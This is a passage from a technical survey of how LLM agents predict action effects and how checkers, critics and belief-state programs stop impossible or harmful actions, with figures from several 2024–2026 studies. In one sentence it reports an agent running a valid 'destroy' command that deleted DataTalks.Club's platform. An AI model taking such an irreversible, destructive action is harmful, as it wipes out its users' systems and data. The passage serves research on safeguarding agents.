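An explicit world model can also be learned from data instead of written as formal rules. The hybrid planner by Song and Cai, whose hallucinated-state rate appeared earlier, uses a neural network trained on recorded actions and their actual results. The network has fewer than 100,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model.

Before each step, the network estimates what each available action would change, whether it is valid and how risky it is. The language model reads these estimates, chooses an action and predicts the result. A program then compares the two predictions:

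C = number of facts that both expect to change ÷ number of facts that either expects to change

Suppose the kitchen agent predicts that opening the fridge will also put the egg in the robot's hand. It is then predicting three changes, to whether the fridge is open, what the hand holds and where the egg is. The network predicts only that the fridge will open, so C is 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. When C is low, the disagreement goes back to the language model, which can revise its prediction or action. A moderate C only raises the action's estimated risk.

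C compares which facts change but not their new values. If the agent predicts that the hand will hold the egg and the network predicts that it will be empty, both predict a change in the hand's state, so C doesn't register a conflict. C also misses any error that the agent and the network both make.

Song and Cai tested the planner on four kinds of task (workflows, chains of software tools, sharing out resources and repairing faults) and on following links through a database of facts:

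| | Language model alone | With the learned network |
|---|---|---|
| Four task types, simulated agent: hallucinated states | 20.5% | 7.9% |
| Four task types, simulated agent: impossible actions | 16.9% | 6.5% |
| Four task types, simulated agent: success | 66.8% | 83.8% |
| Four task types, GPT-4o-mini: hallucinated states | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| Four task types, GPT-4o-mini: success | 100% | 100% |
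| Database of facts, GPT-4o-mini: hallucinated states | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| Database of facts, GPT-4o-mini: success | 83.3% | 87.2% |

To save money, Song and Cai generated the simulated agent's rows without a language model, using a program that imitates an agent's mistakes. They set its error rates from five runs of GPT-4o-mini on one type of task. When they used GPT-4o-mini itself, it completed every task with or without the network. The increase from 66.8% to 83.8% is therefore weak evidence that the method would help a real agent succeed. The evidence that it reduces false predictions is better, because the reduction also appeared in the real runs, though the network increased token use there by about 20%.

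A formula in the paper helps to explain why the method did so much worse on the database. If α is the chance that the comparison detects a false prediction, and β is the chance that the revision then fixes it,

remaining error rate = original error rate × (1 − αβ)

This assumes that a revision never makes a correct prediction false. In the first set of real runs, the false-prediction rate fell from 17.6% to 3.5%, so αβ was about 0.80, meaning that the method fixed roughly four in five false predictions. On the database, αβ was about 0.10, so it fixed roughly one in ten. Without the network, the agent still completed 83.3% of the database tasks although almost 89% of its predictions were false, so an agent can evidently complete some tasks even when most of its predictions are false.

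One clear advantage of this method over asking the same language model to check itself is that a separately trained network has independent evidence about what actions do. The critic in the October study had only the agent's own history, and SIMMER's foresight prompt also relies on the model's own predictions. But the network needs a record of correct transitions to learn from, and a new kitchen doesn't come with one. Song and Cai trained the network on transitions from 500 tasks of each type, in environments where every item had one of five statuses.

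### Keeping probabilities for hidden facts

LLM+P and PDDLCoder assume that someone can describe the starting state correctly. But a robot often has to act without knowing whether a door is open or a cupboard is empty. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) handles this uncertainty with a separate program that keeps a probability for every possible state. The language model receives only these probabilities, not the history of actions and observations, and chooses the next action.

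The program updates the probabilities in two steps. If b(s) is the current probability of state s, it first allows for the action a:

b̄(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s), summed over all states s

T is the chance that the action leads from s to s′. The program then allows for the observation o:

new b(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × b̄(s′) ÷ the sum of these products over all states

Z is the chance of seeing o if the state is now s′.

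For example, say the kitchen robot's hand is empty and the fridge is definitely closed. The robot pulls the door, which opens it 90% of the time. Its camera is right 85% of the time, and it now reports that the fridge is closed. (These numbers are invented.)

| Fridge | Probability after the pull | Chance of a "closed" report | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.61 |
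| closed | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.39 |

The products add up to 0.22, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The fridge is still more likely to be open than closed, even though the camera reported it closed. But if the robot reached for the egg now, there would be a 39% chance that the door was in the way. Looking again would help a lot, because a second "closed" report would lower the probability that the fridge is open to 22%, while an "open" report would raise it to 90%.

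### Listening for a tiger

Chattopadhayay and Halder's simpler test is a standard problem with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening deducts 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe loses an average of 6.5 points (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). After two matching sounds, the agent can be 97% sure which door is safe, and opening it gains an average of 6.7 points.

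GPT-4o, an older model, chose the safe door in 38 of 40 runs when it received the probabilities. It chose the safe door in 32 of 40 runs both when it saw only the latest observation and when it kept its own notes in words. It listened 1.45 times on average with the probabilities, but opened a door immediately in the other two conditions.

That result is promising but fragile. In a further 25-run test of the same design, the agent with the probabilities succeeded only 84% of the time. The average score in the main test was also uncertain. The paper describes the engine's 95% confidence interval as the only one that excludes zero, but the printed interval, −4.41 to 8.24, includes zero.

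The second test was a simulated computer network with six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, so there were 64 possible states. The agent had to work out which machines it could break into. The engine gave no clear advantage. The agent using it scored −2.80 on average, compared with 7.87 for the agent that kept notes and −5.40 for the one that saw only the latest observation. The uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Even with the probabilities, about 86% of the attempted break-ins failed.

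Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that ordinary agents that read their full history handle uncertainty badly, but they didn't test one against their own system. Their abstract lists such an agent, ReAct, among six systems they compared with theirs, but they ran only two of the six, and not ReAct. We therefore don't know whether GPT-4o would have listened longer if it had been shown everything it had heard so far.

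They also prove that the language model and the engine together form a sound decision process, as long as the model sees only the probabilities. The proof shows that the probabilities contain everything in the history that matters for the decision, but it doesn't guarantee that the language model will choose well. The network test suggests that it often doesn't.

### Possibilities nobody listed

The engine needs a complete list of possible states, the chance of every change and the reliability of every observation. The list doubles with each yes-or-no fact, so 6 facts give 64 states, 20 give about a million and 30 give about a billion. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest approximate methods for larger problems but haven't tested them.

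A long list of possible states can still omit the one that matters. In LEAF's task with the nearly invisible lid, a program that lists only open boxes would give the lid zero probability, and no evidence could raise it. Even if the robot sensed the cube stopping at the same height every time, the program would attribute this to the wall or floor of the box. The engine records an observation for a person to review only if it is impossible in every listed state, so it would not flag an observation that a listed state can explain, even badly.

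A missing rule causes the same trouble for a planner, as in the stacked-rings example. PDDLCoder's reviewer can supply the rule if the language model recognises the problem from the description. Nobody had described the lid, so an agent could learn about it only by touching it. LEAF-Lite's instruction to treat an unexpected stop as a sign of a false belief could prompt an agent to do that. None of the methods discussed here includes a similar instruction.

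## Can a checker stop impossible actions before they are carried out?

A checker can stop most impossible actions if somebody has written down what each action requires and the checker has the right information about the environment. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that inspects an agent's typed commands before the computer runs them. The program caught every command with broken syntax or a call to a nonexistent program, and these two checks never rejected a valid command. The same checks would have passed the `destroy` command that deleted DataTalks.Club's platform, because that command was valid.

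### The loop

Checking before acting takes four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The checker compares the action's preconditions with the recorded state.
3. If they all hold, the robot or computer carries out the action. If not, nothing happens and the agent receives the reason.
4. After an action, a program updates the record from what the sensors or the system now show, and the loop starts again.

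Suppose a one-handed robot can reach both a table and a shelf. A cup is on the table, and someone asks the robot to put it on the shelf. The robot can place the cup only if it is holding it, and can pick it up only with an empty hand. The agent begins by trying to place a cup it hasn't picked up:

| Proposed action | Recorded hand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| place cup on shelf | empty | refused: the hand is not holding the cup |
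| pick up cup | empty | carried out, but the cup slips; the camera shows an empty hand |
| place cup on shelf | empty | refused for the same reason |
| pick up cup | empty | carried out; the camera shows the cup in the hand |
| place cup on shelf | cup | carried out |

If the program had recorded the expected effect of the first "pick up cup" instead of updating the record from the camera, the record would have shown the cup in the hand. The next action would have passed the check, and the robot would have opened an empty hand over the shelf.

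A checker can also examine a whole plan in advance, as VAL does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that this lets a system reject a plan before any irreversible step, but the plan must be complete. A check before each action suits agents that decide as they go, though it can't examine actions the agent hasn't proposed yet.

### LLM-Modulo

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the pairing of a language model with outside checkers. The model generates a candidate plan, and a set of critics tests it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether every action is possible. Soft critics evaluate style and preference, and can be language models too. If the plan fails a hard critic, the model receives the critic's feedback and generates another plan. This repeats until a plan passes every hard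 critic or the allowed rounds run out.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a plan that breaks its rules. With sound hard critics, LLM-Modulo never returns such a plan, however poor the model's guesses are, but it may return no plan at all. With feedback from the plan checker VAL, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld puzzles within 15 rounds and 70% of package-delivery tasks. It solved only about 10% of Blocksworld puzzles with disguised names, because it rarely guessed a correct plan for those.

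The title's claim that language models can't plan is out of date, given Gemini 3.1 Pro's puzzle results. But even that model failed about a third of its tasks, so a checker is still useful.

### Can a model check its own plans?

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's criticism of its own answers with sound checkers. They used 100 problems of each type and allowed up to 15 rounds:

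| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker reports the first error | Sound checker, 15 guesses without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |
| Colouring a graph | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |

Self-criticism made results worse on three of the four problems. In a separate test on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so during self-criticism it probably replaced correct solutions with worse ones. It judged Blocksworld plans more accurately, rejecting 24 of 155 correct plans and accepting 64 of 345 wrong ones.

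The last column shows that a model can gain a lot from repeated guessing if a reliable checker identifies correct guesses. In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, GPT-4 solved 60% of the puzzles when it was told only that its plan was wrong, and 87% when it was also told which action had failed and why. These results don't fit well with their conclusion that the content of the criticism matters little. Returning a reason with each refusal therefore seems worthwhile when the errors are violated preconditions.

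Self-criticism works much better when the model checks its plan the way a validator does. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to look up each action's preconditions, check them and write out the resulting state before moving to the next action. With five votes on each criticism, its success rate on small Blocksworld puzzles rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. When the feedback came from the validator VAL instead, the rate reached 91.5%.

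The researchers then removed parts of the prompt, using puzzles with up to seven blocks and no voting. The model solved about 56% of these at the first attempt:

| Criticism prompt | Solved after up to 10 rounds of criticism |
|---|---|
| Action rules and the three-part check | 79.5% |
| The same without the action rules | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-part check | 64.0% |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 57.5% |

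A general request to evaluate the plan therefore had almost no effect. The critic in the October study also had little effect, and it was not told to work out the current state either.

Even with the full prompt, the most common remaining error was accepting a wrong plan, which VAL never does under its rules. The smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve at all on Blocksworld. Self-criticism is a reasonable substitute when no sound checker is available, but a sound checker is more reliable and needs no extra model calls to check a plan.

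### SAGE: rules for a household robot

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a checker for household plans from about 250 lines of ordinary code. It records five things: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. These are its most common rules:

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pick up | The robot has found something and is holding nothing |
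| Place somewhere | The robot is holding something and has arrived there |
| Put in a container | The container is open |
| Open, close, turn on or turn off | The robot has found that object |

A language model divides each task into two to five smaller goals and writes the steps for each. If a step fails, the model rewrites only the remaining steps for that goal. For example, if the robot drops a cup that it was moving to the shelf, the plan for turning off the lamp afterwards stays the same. When the researchers caused one failure per task, this local repair took an average of 1.18 model calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that rewrote the whole remaining plan. All the methods recovered every time.

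The models were small open ones from 2024, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In a test with four of them on 38 tasks, the checker blocked 206 actions. The share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner that wrote its whole plan at once. Three other, more elaborate planners, including SAGE itself, made fewer errors for the checker to catch, and their gains of 1.6 to 8.1 points were not statistically significant.

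Bui and colleagues also removed each component in turn. Without the checker, SAGE could no longer guarantee that every step satisfied the rules. Without local repair, it couldn't recover from failures caused by the rules. Without its memory of successful plans, it covered tasks less well before it had completed any itself.

The paper reports figures only for removing the checker, using 305 tasks in VirtualHome, which has its own scoring rules. The checker raised the share of executable plans by 3.6 to 3.7 percentage points for the two smallest models but lowered it by 1.5 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. It didn't change how often plans reached their goals.

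### Errors that give no warning

Althoubi's program checks two kinds of action, shell commands and edits to program files. It is hard to count errors that produce no error message, so he fixed the correct result of every action before running anything. Each trial could then end in one of three ways:

- success, where the result is correct
- clean failure, where nothing changes and the agent learns that the action failed
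- silent failure, where the action changes the wrong thing and no warning appears

For shell commands, the program checks the syntax, whether the called program exists, and whether each option appears in that program's help text. The test had 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones:

| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0.0% |
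| Also long options, such as `--all` | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Also short options, except ambiguous ones | 95.8% | 7.0% |
| All options | 95.8% | 10.0% |

Every false alarm came from a real option that the program failed to extract from the help text. Skipping ambiguous options let no errors through in this test, but only because none of the invalid commands contained one. The 50% figure also depends on the test having equal numbers of four kinds of error. If real agents mostly invent options, the first two checks will catch far fewer than half of their mistakes.

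The edits show the same trade-off more clearly. An agent may ask to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since gained a line near the top, and the computer will overwrite the wrong lines without complaint. It is safer for the agent to quote the code it wants to replace, because the edit then fails if the quotation doesn't match. Althoubi moved or re-indented code before applying each edit:

| How the edit finds its place | Correct result | Silent failure |
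|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| Closest match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Closest match, refused if uncertain | 51% | 1 in 8,320 trials |

The last method accepts an inexact match only if it is very close and clearly better than the second-best match. This prevents nearly all silent failures, but it also rejects many edits that would have worked. After a rejection, the agent usually only has to try again, so this method is a good choice where a corrupted file could go unnoticed. If thorough tests will run immediately afterwards, accepting the closest match may be better.

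Althoubi created the errors himself. He tested only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, all valid, so his results don't show how many real mistakes the program would catch. Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. Its warnings were right 94% of the time, and its combined score for accuracy and coverage (an F1 of 0.817) implies it caught about 72% of the bad actions.

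### Asking a model whether to act now

Fixed rules can't easily detect that a cookie notice is covering the button an agent is about to click. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model for such cases, which can read both images and text. The paper's system turns recurring office tasks into scripts. Before a script clicks, types or otherwise changes something, the model receives the task, the proposed action, its purpose, the latest view of the screen and a list of earlier actions. The model outputs "yes" if the action should run now and "no" otherwise.

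The system doesn't simply take the more likely answer. It calculates

p_no = probability of "no" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

and blocks the action if p_no is at least 0.78. For example, if "no" has a probability of 0.60 and "yes" has 0.30, p_no is about 0.67 and the action runs, even though "no" was the more likely answer. If the probabilities are 0.72 and 0.18, p_no is 0.80 and the system blocks the action.

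Suh and colleagues favour letting actions through because people expect a working script to run without interruption. To choose a threshold, they propose running the checker without letting it block anything, then counting every action it would have blocked in a successful run as a wrong block. They then take the lowest threshold that keeps wrong blocks within an acceptable limit.

Four actions with invented numbers show what the threshold does:

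| Action | Should it run? | p_no | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the open document | yes | 0.05 | runs | runs |
| Close an editor so that a script can change its file | yes | 0.65 | **wrong block** | runs |
| Type into a form behind a pop-up | no | 0.70 | blocked | **wrong pass** |
| Paste into a spreadsheet that is closed | no | 0.92 | blocked | blocked |

Raising the threshold stops the checker from blocking a good action, but it also lets a bad one through. Only a model that separates good actions from bad ones more clearly could avoid both errors.

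The researchers tested two models at the 0.78 threshold. They measured wrong blocks on working scripts, and wrong passes on 24 actions that had become inappropriate because the computer started in an unexpected state:

| Model | Correct runs with a wrong block | Bad actions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | at most 8.4% | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% to 25.0% | 6 of 24 (25%) |

The two columns count different things. A run counts as wrongly blocked if even one of its actions is wrongly blocked, so in a run of 20 actions, an 8.4% rate corresponds to wrongly blocking only about 0.4% of individual actions. The rates for bad actions may be too favourable, because the researchers had added instructions to the prompt for cases that an earlier version missed in similarly changed starting states.

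With the model, nobody has to foresee every obstacle on a screen, but it misses many bad actions. Each check also takes about 1.5 seconds, compared with about 2.5 milliseconds for Althoubi's command checker. Some actions, such as sending an email directly through a mail service, leave nothing on the screen to inspect, so Suh and colleagues recommend a separate safeguard for those.

### When a rule is missing

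A checker with fixed rules lets through any error that its rules don't cover. On SAGE's longer tasks, 53% of steps named an object that wasn't in the list of visible objects, compared with 55% for a planner without the checker. Some of those objects may have been inside cupboards, but the checker evidently did little to stop steps that named the others.

A checker can look for evidence against each action instead of checking a fixed list. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called BlackSwan. Before an agent changes anything, the model states what the action should achieve and lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It then investigates each possible problem using only actions that change nothing. If the evidence confirms a problem, the agent has to draft a different action.

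In their example, someone asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message. A check for supporting evidence would approve this action, but a search for reasons it could be wrong might lead the agent to read the messages.

With extended reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% of the harder tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, without checks and 84.7% with BlackSwan. A method that looked for evidence in favour of each action reached 63.5% in the same tests and 69.8% in its own paper. Most errors in such tasks are probably unwanted actions rather than impossible ones, but BlackSwan's search could also reveal a false assumption about a file or an account. It still depends on the model suspecting the right problem, and it doesn't block an action if the model can't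 confirm or rule out the suspicion.

### When the recorded state is wrong

Correct rules don't help if the record is false. If someone takes the cup out of the robot's hand and the record doesn't change, the checker will allow "place cup on shelf". It could also refuse a possible action if the record showed a cup in a hand that was actually empty.

In software, the best way to keep a checker from relying on an outdated record is to inspect the live system. StateMirror does this by reading the current files and packages immediately before each action. A robot can look again, but its camera may miss something important, such as the nearly invisible lid in LEAF. A checker can also examine the result of an action. ToolGate rejects an empty result when its rules require the tool to return something, so the agent doesn't mistake the call for progress.

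When StateMirror can't establish a fact, it lets the action through. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which applies fixed rules to agents' tool calls, also lets a call through if the checking code crashes. This avoids needless interruptions and makes sense for a file search, but it would be better to refuse a database deletion that the checker can't verify.

### When the action is possible but harmful

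Latent failures, such as the salad cut on a contaminated board, pass every ordinary precondition check. A checker that only blocks impossible steps could make latent failures more common, as step-by-step feedback did in the kitchen study.

A checker can catch a hazard if its designers add that hazard to the state and the rules, as SIMMER does with contamination. Checking the whole plan can also detect a stove that the robot never turns off, which a check of a single action would miss unless it looked ahead. Both methods work only for hazards that somebody has thought of.

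### When the agent can't recover

An agent may not know what to do after a checker refuses an action. In coding runs that Shan and colleagues studied, agents never retried the intended command after 30.3% of the traced errors. In those cases, they continued for a median of 18 more steps and eventually failed the task. These agents had received ordinary error messages after the command failed. When StateMirror gave more specific warnings before a call ran, agents corrected about 95% of the bad calls. In a live test on 79 tasks, the warnings cut running time by 15.8% but didn't increase the number of tasks completed.

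SAGE's local repair is another way to recover from a refusal, but no repair will help if the task is infeasible. The agent would keep proposing actions that the checker refuses. *Think Before You Act* (2026) limits this by telling the agent to reply to the user after a second refusal instead of calling the tool again. Suh and colleagues' system can hand a blocked task to another agent or a person.

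### The cost of writing the rules

SAGE's household actions need only 16 rules. AppWorld has 457 functions. If writing and testing the rules for each function took 20 minutes (a figure invented for illustration), the job would take about 150 hours, with more work whenever an app changed. An agent on the open web could encounter a new form on every page.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having a language model draft the rules and an expert correct them once for each environment. The expert is needed because a model can omit preconditions, as PDDLCoder's often did. Programs can also learn rules from recorded attempts. Bui and colleagues recovered 14 of their 16 rules this way in familiar simulated rooms and 13 in new houses. Collecting those records on a robot would mean letting some actions fail, which may be unsafe.

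A short list of rules can still catch many impossible actions. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, one rule about cancellation eligibility accounted for most of the improvement from a set of four. Of the 9,595 bad tool calls that Shan and colleagues found in coding runs, more than 85% involved files and folders or the names of Python modules and functions. The same few checks can therefore serve many software projects. A team can write those first and use slower model-based checks only for actions that the rules don't cover.
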